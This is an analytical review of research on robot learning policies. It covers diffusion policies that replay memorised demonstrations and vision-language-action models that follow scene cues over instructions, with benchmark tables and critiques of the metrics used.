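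This result applies only to a perfect minimiser at the training observations. The loss doesn't determine what a network does with a new image, and real networks only approximate the minimiser. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2026) presents theory and experiments in which networks learn a smoothed version of the ideal denoising direction and so generate points between the training samples. In drawings of simple shapes, He and colleagues similarly found that the large network filled short gaps between neighbouring points but not wide ones. How a robot policy behaves between its demonstrations therefore has to be tested experimentally.

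### The cup experiment

He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist. They recorded one demonstration at each of 30 positions, evenly spaced over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The policy succeeded at all 30. They then ran four kinds of test:

- **Between positions:** the cup stood midway between trained positions.
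- **Across the empty square:** they moved the cup slowly from one trained position to another through the area without demonstrations.
- **Beyond the edge:** they moved the cup gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- **Distractors:** the cup stayed at a trained position while they added objects such as tape and a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

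He and colleagues report that in every case the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training sequences. In the first test, with the cup between four trained positions, the movement closely matched the demonstration for one of the four. A policy that had learned how the movement depends on the cup's position should have produced an intermediate movement there and become gradually worse in the next two tests. Replacing the workspace with an image of a cat might have been expected to cause erratic motion, but when the images were very unfamiliar, the policy tended to fall back on the same one or two sequences.

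### What the similarity score measures

To quantify this, He and colleagues compare each movement $r$ with the two training sequences nearest to it, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Writing $d$ for the average distance between matched points on two sequences, they define

$$S = 1-\frac{d(r,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

An exact replay of a training sequence scores 1. If the two training sequences are 10 centimetres apart, a movement 1 centimetre from the nearer one scores 0.9, and one halfway between them scores 0.5.

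The score is relative to the spacing of the demonstrations, so the same value can correspond to very different behaviour. If the neighbours are 40 centimetres apart, a movement that misses the nearest one by 4 centimetres still scores 0.9. Interpolation also doesn't always score 0.5. When a cup stands at the centre of a square of four trained positions, a movement aimed correctly at it scores only about 0.29, because the centre is further from each corner than the midpoint of a side is.

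A high score also can't show that a policy recalled the movement, since the correct action may match a demonstration. At a trained position, any good policy should score close to 1. In the distractor tests, the cup hadn't moved, so a policy that recognised the cup and ignored the hammer would score as high as one that replayed a recording. The diffusion policy matched the correct demonstration in five of seven distractor scenes. The pictures of animals replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera may still have supplied useful information.

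The tests between trained positions are more informative because the correct movement there differs from every recording. But the score measures recall, not success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the recalled movements were effective.

In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues add two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. The average score was 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for placing a square ring on a peg, with average deviations of 2.0 and 4.4 millimetres from the nearest recording. By these figures, neighbouring demonstrations were only about 17 and 24 millimetres apart. When recordings are that close together, replaying one produces nearly the same movement as working out a new path to the target.

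### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a vector. To train it, they make two altered copies of each frame, with vectors $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and minimise

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/0.4\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/0.4\big)}$$

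where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the other vectors in the training batch, including $z_i'$. This pulls copies of the same frame together and pushes different frames apart. The loss contains no actions, so the encoder learns which scenes look alike without learning which of them call for the same movement.

ALT then stores the vector of every training frame. When the robot runs, ALT encodes the current observation, finds the most similar stored vector and plays the actions that followed that frame in the recording. If the highest similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot switches to a safe fallback.

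The table compares a version of ALT that doesn't use the gripper's pose with the diffusion policy and with a search for the training image whose pixels match best.

| Policy | Task completed, trained positions | Correct demonstration chosen, seven distractor scenes | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 63% | 6 | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 5 | 2.65 s |
| ALT, $\gamma=0.75$ | 100% | 5, with the other 2 flagged | 0.009 s |

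ALT is nearly 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and takes up 45.5 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes. At a threshold of 0.9, the same version flagged all seven distractor scenes, so the choice of threshold determines how much clutter a scene can contain before it is flagged.

ALT's perfect success rate was measured at the trained positions, where replaying the right recording is the correct behaviour. It shows that lookup is sufficient for that test, but not that the diffusion policy uses it. The pixel search identified the correct demonstration at every trained position but completed only 63 per cent of the tasks, so the way a policy judges similarity matters as much as the recordings it has.

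### When recall is useful

He et al. consider memorisation an advantage for robots, although it is usually a defect in image generators. Camera images vary greatly, but a single task needs only a limited range of arm movements, and a demonstrator has completed every stored movement. When demonstrations are too sparse to show how the movement should change with the cup's position, copying a nearby demonstration may be safer than guessing. Repeated lookups let the robot respond as the scene changes.

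He and colleagues also tested whether the policy needs to overfit. With a third of the data held out, the validation denoising loss was lowest at about step 650, when the policy still couldn't reproduce the training movements accurately. They conclude that overfitting is necessary. The test shows that stopping at that step is too early, but not that a good policy has to memorise, because the denoising error and the error in the finished actions need not be lowest at the same time.

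The advantage disappears when the correct movement is far from every recording. In the red-cup example, the closest stored image may well lead the gripper left again after a swap. A diffusion policy also gives no warning when this happens. A lookup table has a similarity value to check, but that would help little here because the swapped scene looks familiar.

ALT is also limited because it must store and search every training frame. He et al. expect that it won't scale well to large datasets, and all their experiments use small ones.

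### Policies that interpolate

For the 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the team also trained ACT, a transformer that predicts action chunks, and GR00T, a pretrained VLA model, on the same data. The diffusion policy again recalled demonstrated movements. ACT and GR00T both interpolated between them, but ACT coped badly with unfamiliar scenes while GR00T remained robust. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's response to unfamiliar situations as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

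GR00T also generates its actions by denoising, so denoising alone does not make a policy replay recordings. Pretraining more likely explains the difference, though GR00T also has a different architecture. The result fits the behaviour of π0.5, another pretrained model, which can still pick up objects several centimetres from their usual places.

The policies differ less clearly in their scores than in their descriptions. According to PaperNotes' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, an online summary of the paper, the diffusion policy scored 0.94 at trained positions but 0.69 when the cup crossed the empty square, where GR00T scored 0.73. If these second-hand figures are right, the diffusion policy often departed from its recordings in the square, and one could not tell from the score alone that it is the policy that memorises.

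He et al. attribute the variety in a diffusion policy's behaviour to slight randomness in which recording it recalls. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman et al. (2025) provide related evidence from flow policies. They drew many actions at moments when several seemed reasonable, such as when a robot could push a T-shaped block from either side, and the actions formed one cluster each time. Executing the average of 64 draws instead of a single draw lowered success only from 97 to 95 per cent on the block task and from 80 to 76 per cent on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task. Averaging two quite different recordings would probably have done more damage, so these policies seem to settle on one kind of action for each observation.

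Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. The demonstrations rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly identical observations, so a network can fit both actions by switching abruptly as the observation changes. Ordinary regression policies also switched abruptly between demonstrated behaviours, so this is not specific to diffusion. With matched architectures, regression policies performed about as well as flow policies on most of 28 benchmarks.

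Flow policies did better than regression policies on tasks that require high precision. After small disturbances, their actions also stayed closer to the space spanned by expert actions at neighbouring states. Both an exact copy and a blend of neighbouring actions lie in that space, so either recall or blending could explain this finding.

### How the amount of data changes the result

Chew Chia and colleagues designed a synthetic task that avoids the main weakness of the similarity score. Each observation and each action consists of 16 numbers. Whether an action is valid depends only on its first number, which must fall within one of four ranges that shift with the observation. The other 15 are random, so a policy is unlikely to match a training action in all 16 unless it has memorised that action. An action counts as retrieved if its distance from the nearest training action is at most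 5 per cent of the average distance between two of the demonstrator's actions. New actions from the demonstrator almost never meet this criterion.

Policies trained on 1,000 actions showed high retrieval at their training observations. When each observation came with a single action, the policy reproduced only one of the four valid actions, and drawing more samples did not recover the others. With 100,000 actions, still one per observation, retrieval was close to zero and the policy closely matched the demonstrator's range of actions, because it had learned from neighbouring observations which other actions the demonstrator might have taken.

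Even with 1,000 actions, the policies were not complete lookup tables, which would return a stored action for any observation, however far from the training data. Retrieval fell as the test observations moved further from the training ones, and it fell fastest for the policy with one action per observation. Recall appears more persistent in the cup experiment, but its measure could not rule out chance matches in this way.

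The synthetic task does not show how many robot demonstrations would be enough. Chew Chia and colleagues judge that typical robot datasets are in or near the range where policies memorise. In their simulated truck-unloading task, a policy trained on ordinary recordings directed all ten sampled movements at the same grasp, although four were possible.

### How longer training changes it

The length of training also matters. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, drawn from 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task. They compared the policies' actions on the same observations from the remaining 600, using the same starting noise. The actions should become more alike if the policies learn the task, and drift apart if each policy memorises its own demonstrations. As training continued, the actions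 first converged and then diverged.

Sun and colleagues also measured the distance between each policy's actions and its training set, and divided it by the same distance for expert actions from the held-out demonstrations. The expert distance shows how close a correct new action normally comes to a recording, a baseline that the similarity score lacks. The ratio fell as training continued, so the policies' actions were moving closer to their own recordings. Prediction errors on held-out data grew mainly when little noise remained, which is when the ideal velocity points almost entirely towards one stored chunk.

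These policies learned something general before they began to specialise, so the tendency to recall trajectories grows with training. Later versions could still succeed more often on average, which agrees with He and colleagues' view that fitting the recordings closely can help, but they could no longer succeed from some starting positions. Suppose an early version succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts from one position and 10 per cent from another, while a later version succeeds in 70 and 0 per cent. The average rises from 30 to 35 per cent. But in 32 attempts from each position, the early version will almost certainly succeed at least once from both, while the later version will never succeed from the harder one.

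This loss affects further training. Sun and colleagues collected equal numbers of runs from an earlier and a final version with similar average success, added the successful runs to the original data and trained new policies. On the threading task, the policy trained with the earlier version's runs succeeded in 37.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 32.1 per cent for the policy trained with the final version's runs.

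## Following the scene and ignoring the instruction

A diffusion policy without language input can choose movements only from its sensor data. A VLA model also receives an instruction, but if each training scene appears with only one task, it can still choose from the scene alone, which researchers call a vision shortcut. Suppose every recording with a drawer in view came with the instruction "open the drawer". The policy can then fit the data by opening any drawer it recognises, and it may do so even when the user asks for something else.

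### How little the instruction adds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, trace the shortcut to an imbalance in robot data. A demonstration contains many camera frames, each with its own action, but only one instruction. Demonstrations with different instructions rarely contain similar frames, so most frames reveal which instruction came with them. If $v$ stands for the images and $\ell$ for the instruction, the uncertainty about the instruction given the images is at most some small number $\epsilon$:

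$$H(\ell\mid v)\le\epsilon$$

This limits how much the instruction can reveal about the action $a$ once the policy has the images:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\epsilon$$

The lowest possible training loss is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses the instruction and $H(a\mid v)$ for one that doesn't. The difference between them is exactly $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, so

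$$\mathcal L_{\text{with instruction}}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{images only}}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{with instruction}}+\epsilon$$

When $\epsilon$ is zero, a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the recordings as well as one that uses it. Xu and colleagues conclude that training produces the images-only policy because it is simpler. *APT* (2026) adds that gradient descent favours this policy when the action expert starts from random weights.

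The inequality alone does not establish either claim, since in most LIBERO suites a policy could use the instruction equally well to choose what to do. One reason to expect the policy to rely on the images instead is that it has to process them anyway to guide the gripper.

### Removing the instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three fine-tuned policies on LIBERO with and without the instruction. One was OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of continuous actions instead of action tokens. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

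| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
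| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT's performance barely drops on the Object suite. Fang and colleagues write that all three policies retain high performance, but π0's average of 18.5 per cent seems to contradict this.

All three policies had always received an instruction in training, so removing it may disrupt them regardless of what they learned from it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LangForce* by training a model without instructions from the start. It completed 90.2 per cent of the Spatial tasks, 99.6 per cent of Object and 86.0 per cent of Long, close to the results of the same model trained with instructions. On Goal it completed 9.8 per cent, compared with 97.4 per cent for the model trained with instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the model scored 44.6 per cent when trained without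 instructions and 47.8 per cent when trained with them.

Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The model without instructions had a final loss of 0.13, over 60 per cent higher than the 0.08 of the model with instructions, though they call the two losses comparable. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with tasks similar to those in the recordings, the model without instructions succeeded in almost no trials. An ordinary model trained with instructions on the same collections succeeded in 55.2 per cent, so it can't have been relying on images alone.

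### Why the Goal suite behaves differently

The ten Goal tasks share one layout, so a policy that always carries out the same task would succeed in 10 per cent of trials. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score about the same without instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) confirmed this explanation by checking which task each run had completed. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, OpenVLA-OFT defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove.

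Xie and Alanwar also kept the scene fixed and replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in it. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97 per cent of runs. On the Object suite, it completed the instructed task in 0 to 1 per cent of runs and carried out the scene's original task in almost all the others. These policies were each trained on one suite, but a single policy trained on all four gave nearly the same result, with 98 per cent on Goal and 0 per cent on Object.

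This result helps decide between explanations. Fang and colleagues point out that a VLA model typically receives dozens of language tokens but hundreds or thousands of visual ones, which could weaken the instruction's influence. Xu and colleagues add that fine-tuning can overwrite the vision-language model's language abilities. Both effects may contribute, but neither explains why the same weights follow instructions in one suite and ignore them in another, where the suites differ in whether the scene already identifies the task.

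The Goal suite also exposes a weakness in the argument from a small $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ is an average over frames. Suppose each Goal recording has 100 frames, and the arm's position reveals the task after the first 10. The average uncertainty about the instruction is then only a tenth of the initial 3.3 bits, yet a policy without the instruction would still fail nine tasks in ten. As with the traffic light, the decision that matters occurs in a few frames. Only the instruction can settle it, so training still rewards the policy for using the instruction.

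A policy can still follow the instruction when a cue in the scene also identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, using a different colour for each task. In tests where the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent for a policy trained without squares. They suggest that the pretrained model could already use the instruction to fit the data, so it didn't have to learn to use the square. On their account, the policy follows the layout instead of the instruction in the Object suite because the vision encoder already represents the layout.

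Gerigk and colleagues found that SmolVLA became more prone to shortcuts when they replaced its vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, or with Qwen2.5-VL. Of the models they compared, Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general benchmarks, so a stronger vision-language model doesn't necessarily produce a policy that follows instructions better.

### Blank, generic, shuffled and masked instructions

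Removing the instruction is the extreme case of corrupting it. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, tested π0 and π0.5 with several degrees of corruption:

- **Blank:** an empty instruction.
- **Generic:** a phrase such as "Do something".
- **Shuffled:** the original words in random order.
- **Masked:** a mask marker replaces each word with a probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.

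The next two tables give success rates in per cent, first for π0 and then for π0.5.

| π0 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| Shuffled | 83.0 | 97.4 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| Masked, 20% | 53.4 | 90.2 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| Masked, 40% | 15.2 | 75.0 | 33.0 | 46.8 |
| Masked, 60% | 7.4 | 51.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Masked, 80% | 0.8 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
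| Generic | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| Blank | 29.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |

| π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| Shuffled | 96.4 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| Masked, 20% | 95.0 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| Masked, 40% | 87.2 | 90.8 | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| Masked, 60% | 71.8 | 79.2 | 43.4 | 83.8 |
| Masked, 80% | 60.0 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 74.0 |
| Generic | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
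| Blank | 65.0 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 72.0 |

With a blank instruction, π0.5's success rates are within 5 points of those from Fang and colleagues on every suite. As more words are masked, its success rate on Goal drops steadily towards the 10 per cent it would get by always performing one default task, while on Long it never falls below 72 per cent.

Shuffling the words of the instruction makes little difference to π0.5, even on Goal, where the policy depends on the instruction. Goal's ten familiar tasks are easy to tell apart by their words alone, so a policy can succeed there without learning how word order affects meaning.

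π0 does worse with 80 per cent of the instruction's words masked than with no instruction. On Spatial, it succeeds in 0.8 per cent of trials with the masked instruction and 29.8 per cent with a blank one. The mask markers evidently disturb the policy themselves, so a drop in success under masking can't measure how much the policy relied on the missing words.

Zhan and colleagues also reworded the Goal instructions without changing the task. With simple synonyms, π0.5 succeeded in 95.0 per cent of trials. When a description replaced each object's name, so that the wine bottle became a sealed container for "grape-based drinks", success fell to 30.4 per cent. When the instruction mentioned an irrelevant object, as in "regardless of the drawers being open or closed", the success rate was 68.6 per cent. A policy can therefore use the instruction to select a task and still often fail when the instruction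 is reworded without changing its meaning.

### What success without an instruction proves

OpenVLA-OFT completes 98 per cent of the Object tasks without an instruction, so the scene alone must be sufficient for that suite. The test doesn't show what the policy would do if the instruction and the scene disagreed. A policy that relies on the scene when it has no instruction may still follow an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

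π0.5 illustrates the difference. On the Object suite, Xie and Alanwar found that it completed 62 to 72 per cent of the tasks with unreadable instructions. When the instruction named another object in the scene, however, it carried out the scene's original task in only 30 per cent of runs. It completed the requested task in 28 per cent and neither task in 42 per cent. The instruction clearly affected what the arm did, though often not in the right way. For OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, the scene determined the outcome in both tests.

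Changes to training can also raise a policy's success without an instruction while making it follow instructions either better or worse. The full method of Zhan and colleagues raised π0.5's average success with blank instructions from 50 to 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy trained with this method on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, and it reached the requested object in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary π0.5. When Fang and colleagues randomly left out the instruction during training, the share of runs with new instructions in which π0.5 touched the requested object fell from 39 to 10 per cent.

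Zhan and colleagues count higher success with blank instructions as greater robustness, but a robot that starts pouring drinks without a request is not obviously better than one that waits.

### Instructions that conflict with the scene

To test conflicts directly, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's layouts but asks for something else that is possible in them. Its 50 tasks form four suites:

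- **CF-Spatial:** the target is an object that was only part of the background in training.
- **CF-Object:** the target is a different object in the scene.
- **CF-Long:** a task with several steps involves new targets.
- **CF-OOD:** the target is an object that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

They recorded whether the gripper touched the target object and whether the robot finished the task, both for the requested task and for the scene's original training task. The table shows percentages averaged over the four suites. X-VLA is a 0.9-billion-parameter model.

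| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched training object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The last column is the strongest evidence of a shortcut. A policy may fail at a new task because the grasp is too difficult, but that difficulty wouldn't lead it to complete the old task instead. Zhang and colleagues reran three of the suites with π0.5, and the success rates on the requested tasks were within half a point of the original rates.

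Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials on CF-Spatial scenes. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a new instruction, some grasps were at the requested object, but others were still at the training object. Without an instruction, most were at the training object. The new instruction affected the policy, but the policy often still followed the scene.

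They then removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. The next table gives the results in per cent.

| Policy | Touched requested object, before | After removal | Completed requested task, before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |

On average, success rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so the policies could perform many of the movements they had not selected before. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training object had drawn the policies away from the requested one. But removing any object also leaves fewer wrong ones to touch. Removing an unrelated object for comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

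The figures for CF-Object may exaggerate how often policies follow the scene. According to Zhang and colleagues, every task in the original Object suite keeps its target at one of two fixed positions. A policy that goes to the place where the requested object stood in training will therefore often arrive at the scene's usual target by coincidence. In their own test, which used five scenes where the two places differ, they recorded where the gripper first closed after a request for another object:

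| Policy | Runs | First closed at the scene's usual target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The three π models usually went to a familiar place that matched the instruction, so they made a different mistake from the first three. SmolVLA had taken no shortcuts when Gerigk and colleagues tied each task to a camera angle, but here it followed the scene in most runs. A policy that resists one visual cue may still depend on another.

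### Conflicts on a real robot

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. They tested each instruction ten times. In a scene with three identical cups, the main task was to pick up the middle one. The robot went to the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left cup, and in seven of ten when asked for the right. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it made this kind of mistake only once in 20 requests for the two drinks with one demonstration each, perhaps because the cans, unlike the cups, look different from one another.

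Some errors in these experiments are not returns to the main task. In another scene, there were three identical cans of corn, one on the table, one on a plate and one in a bowl, and the main task used the can on the table. In 20 trials with the other two instructions, the robot never went to that can. It confused the plate and the bowl seven times, which suggests difficulty with the location words rather than a habit tied to the scene.

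The shortcut can also affect the order and number of steps. After demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often kept that order when the instruction reversed it. When told to place only the apple, it frequently added the banana. Once the apple is on the tray, the scene looks the same as it did halfway through the demonstrations, when the next step was always to fetch the banana.

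## Letting the instruction pick a familiar motion

A robot that fetches the banana because the apple is already on the tray is choosing its task from the scene. Other policies use the instruction to select a movement they learned in training, whether or not it fits the current scene. When the request changes, such a policy may switch from one demonstrated task to another, and both tasks can be wrong. Chen and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding. It resembles the lookup policy, except that the cameras still guide the arm during the selected movement.

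### What policies do when they fail

A success rate shows how often a policy fails, but not what it does instead. Chen and colleagues made targeted changes to the instruction or the scene in LIBERO tasks and recorded 381 rollouts, or runs, of a fine-tuned π0.5. An annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the task required after the change, and the other demonstrated tasks. The table gives the number of rollouts with each outcome.

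| Suite | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Mixture | Followed the change | No coherent movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 120 |
| Long | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| Object | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 69 |
| Spatial | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 | 120 |
| All | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 | 381 |

The first three outcomes, which Chen and colleagues call retrieval-like, make up 69 per cent of the rollouts. In another 27 per cent, the policy followed the change at least approximately. Only 4 per cent were collapses, in which the arm made no coherent movement, so when this policy failed, it usually repeated a recognisable motion from its training.

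The 69 per cent figure depends on which changes the researchers tested. The familiar movement could still be correct after two kinds of change, shifting the target by 10 centimetres and rewording the description of where the bowl starts. Excluding both raises the retrieval-like share to 87 per cent of 291 rollouts.

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts and agreed with the first in 91 per cent of cases on whether a rollout was retrieval-like. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for this judgement and 0.61 for the seven detailed labels, so the broad result is more reliable than the exact breakdown. Chen and colleagues also ran an automatic check on 99 Goal rollouts labelled as retrieval. In 88 per cent of them, the nearest demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named.

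GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly on the same 381 tests. Of its rollouts, 73 per cent were retrieval-like, 14 per cent followed the change and 13 per cent collapsed. Collapses were more common than with π0.5 and occurred mostly on the Goal suite.

The Goal results are the clearest evidence that the instruction selects the movement. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction would not switch tasks when the instruction changed. When Chen and colleagues changed only the verb, π0.5 kept to the original task in 27 of 33 rollouts. When they changed several parts of the instruction at once, it kept to the original task in 7 of 30 and switched to another demonstrated task in 21.

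In the other suites, either the instruction or the scene could have caused a return to the original task. On Long, π0.5 kept to the original task in 53 of 60 rollouts when one object or the destination in the instruction changed, but in only 3 of 12 when an instruction from a different task replaced the whole sentence. The instruction therefore seems to matter there too, though 12 rollouts is a small sample.

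On Spatial, changing the object or destination named in the instruction had little effect on π0.5. It still carried out the original placement in all 30 rollouts where the instruction named a new destination, and in 24 of 30 where it named a new object. Every training instruction in that suite names the same black bowl, so the policy never had to use the object's name in those scenes.

### Choosing a target and tracking it

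On the Object suite, Chen and colleagues left the instruction alone and changed only the scene, in three ways:

- **Shift:** they moved the target by 10 centimetres. The policy followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts.
- **Swap:** they exchanged the target with another object. The policy kept to its original movement in 25 of 30 rollouts and picked up the right object in 3.
- **Swap and shift:** they exchanged the two objects, then moved the one now in the target's old place by 10 centimetres. In all nine rollouts, the policy tracked that object to its new position and ignored the one the instruction named.

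The third test, like the tests with gradually shifted targets, shows that the policy was not replaying fixed coordinates, because the arm went to the object's actual position. The policy used its cameras to adjust a reach towards the usual place, but not to find the object it was supposed to pick up.

The test doesn't show whether the instruction or the rest of the scene led the policy to that place, because the instruction was the same as in training and the rest of the scene was familiar. A tester has to change the instruction and keep the scene the same to find out which one did.

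### From the internal state to the arm

If the instruction selects the movement, the selection should be detectable inside the network before the arm moves. π0.5's vision-language model splits the images and the instruction into tokens and computes two vectors for each token, called a key and a value. The action expert compares its own vectors with the keys to decide how much weight to give each value. The images and the instruction can affect the movement only through the stored keys and values, which are called the cache.

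Chen and colleagues first tested whether the cache predicts the wrong task. They took 45 Goal rollouts in which an altered instruction had led π0.5 to another demonstrated task, and for each one they:

1. computed the cache for the original scene with the altered instruction;
2. computed ten more caches for the same scene, one with each of the suite's demonstrated instructions;
3. ranked the ten by their similarity to the first, using the network's final layer.

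The task the robot actually carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and among the top three in 43. Guessing would put it first in four or five. A comparison based only on shared words, weighted toward rare ones, put it first in 22.

The scene was the same in every cache, so the ranking reflects differences between the instructions. The cache therefore contains information about the coming mistake that word overlap misses. But word overlap is a weak baseline, and a language model that recognises synonyms might also beat 22 without being connected to a robot. This result alone doesn't show that the cache's contents cause the mistake.

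Chen and colleagues then replaced π0.5's cache while it worked on one Object task. At every prediction, they substituted a cache from another task, computed from that task's instruction and first images. They tested all 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the second task's object was also in the first task's scene, with four rollouts per pair. In control rollouts, the policy kept its own task's cache. GR00T-N1.7 has no such cache, so they replaced the features that its action-generating part takes as input.

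| Outcome, out of 200 rollouts | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended nearer the other task's object, control | 0 | 0 |
| Ended nearer the other task's object, replaced state | 109 | 121 |
| Completed the original task, control | 200 | 200 |
| Completed the original task, replaced state | 0 | 0 |
| Completed the other task, replaced state | 0 | 0 |

The intervention shows that this internal state influences where the arm goes, but the words alone may not have this effect, because the replacement also contained images of the other scene. Those images were frozen at the start of the task, so the policy couldn't see what the arm was doing. That could be enough to explain why it never completed either task.

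The results for π0.5 were also close to all or nothing, with all four rollouts redirected in 25 of the pairs and none in 21. This may be because the arm headed for the place where the other object stood in that object's training scene. The suite has only two usual target positions, so in many pairs that place would be where the original object already stood.

Two narrower tests separate the instruction's effect from that of the images, though they measure only predicted movements. In the 45 Goal cases, Chen and colleagues kept the images fixed and inserted the cache for each demonstrated instruction in turn. The predicted movement shifted towards the inserted task's demonstration, with an average cosine of 0.44 (1 means exactly the same direction), compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. On recordings from a real arm, replacing only the instruction's part of the cache changed the predicted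 target in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing only the visual part changed it in about a fifth.

### The word "red" as a command to move down

A policy may fail a LIBERO test because it can't make the new movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a simulated benchmark designed to rule out this explanation. In its instruction test, every object and position also appears in training, so the policies have already learned the movements they need.

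In a coffee-making task, the robot has to grasp either a red or a blue object, one nearer the top of the scene and the other nearer the bottom. The red object was at the bottom in demonstrations with colour words and at the top in those with position words. The test swaps these layouts, so the policy receives the word "red" when the red object is at the top. The table shows how often, in per cent, three fine-tuned policies grasped the correct object.

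| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" (now at the top) | "Blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

If a policy ignored the instruction when choosing between the objects, its two success rates for a pair of words would add up to at most 100%. GR00T-N1.6's rates add up to 200% for the position words, so it clearly responds to language. For the colour words they add up to 10%, because it almost always goes to the wrong object. It had learned to move down when given the word "red", wherever the red object was.

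Its perfect score on "top" and "bottom" isn't evidence of understanding either. Those words call for the same directions in both layouts, so a fixed link between word and direction is enough to get them right.

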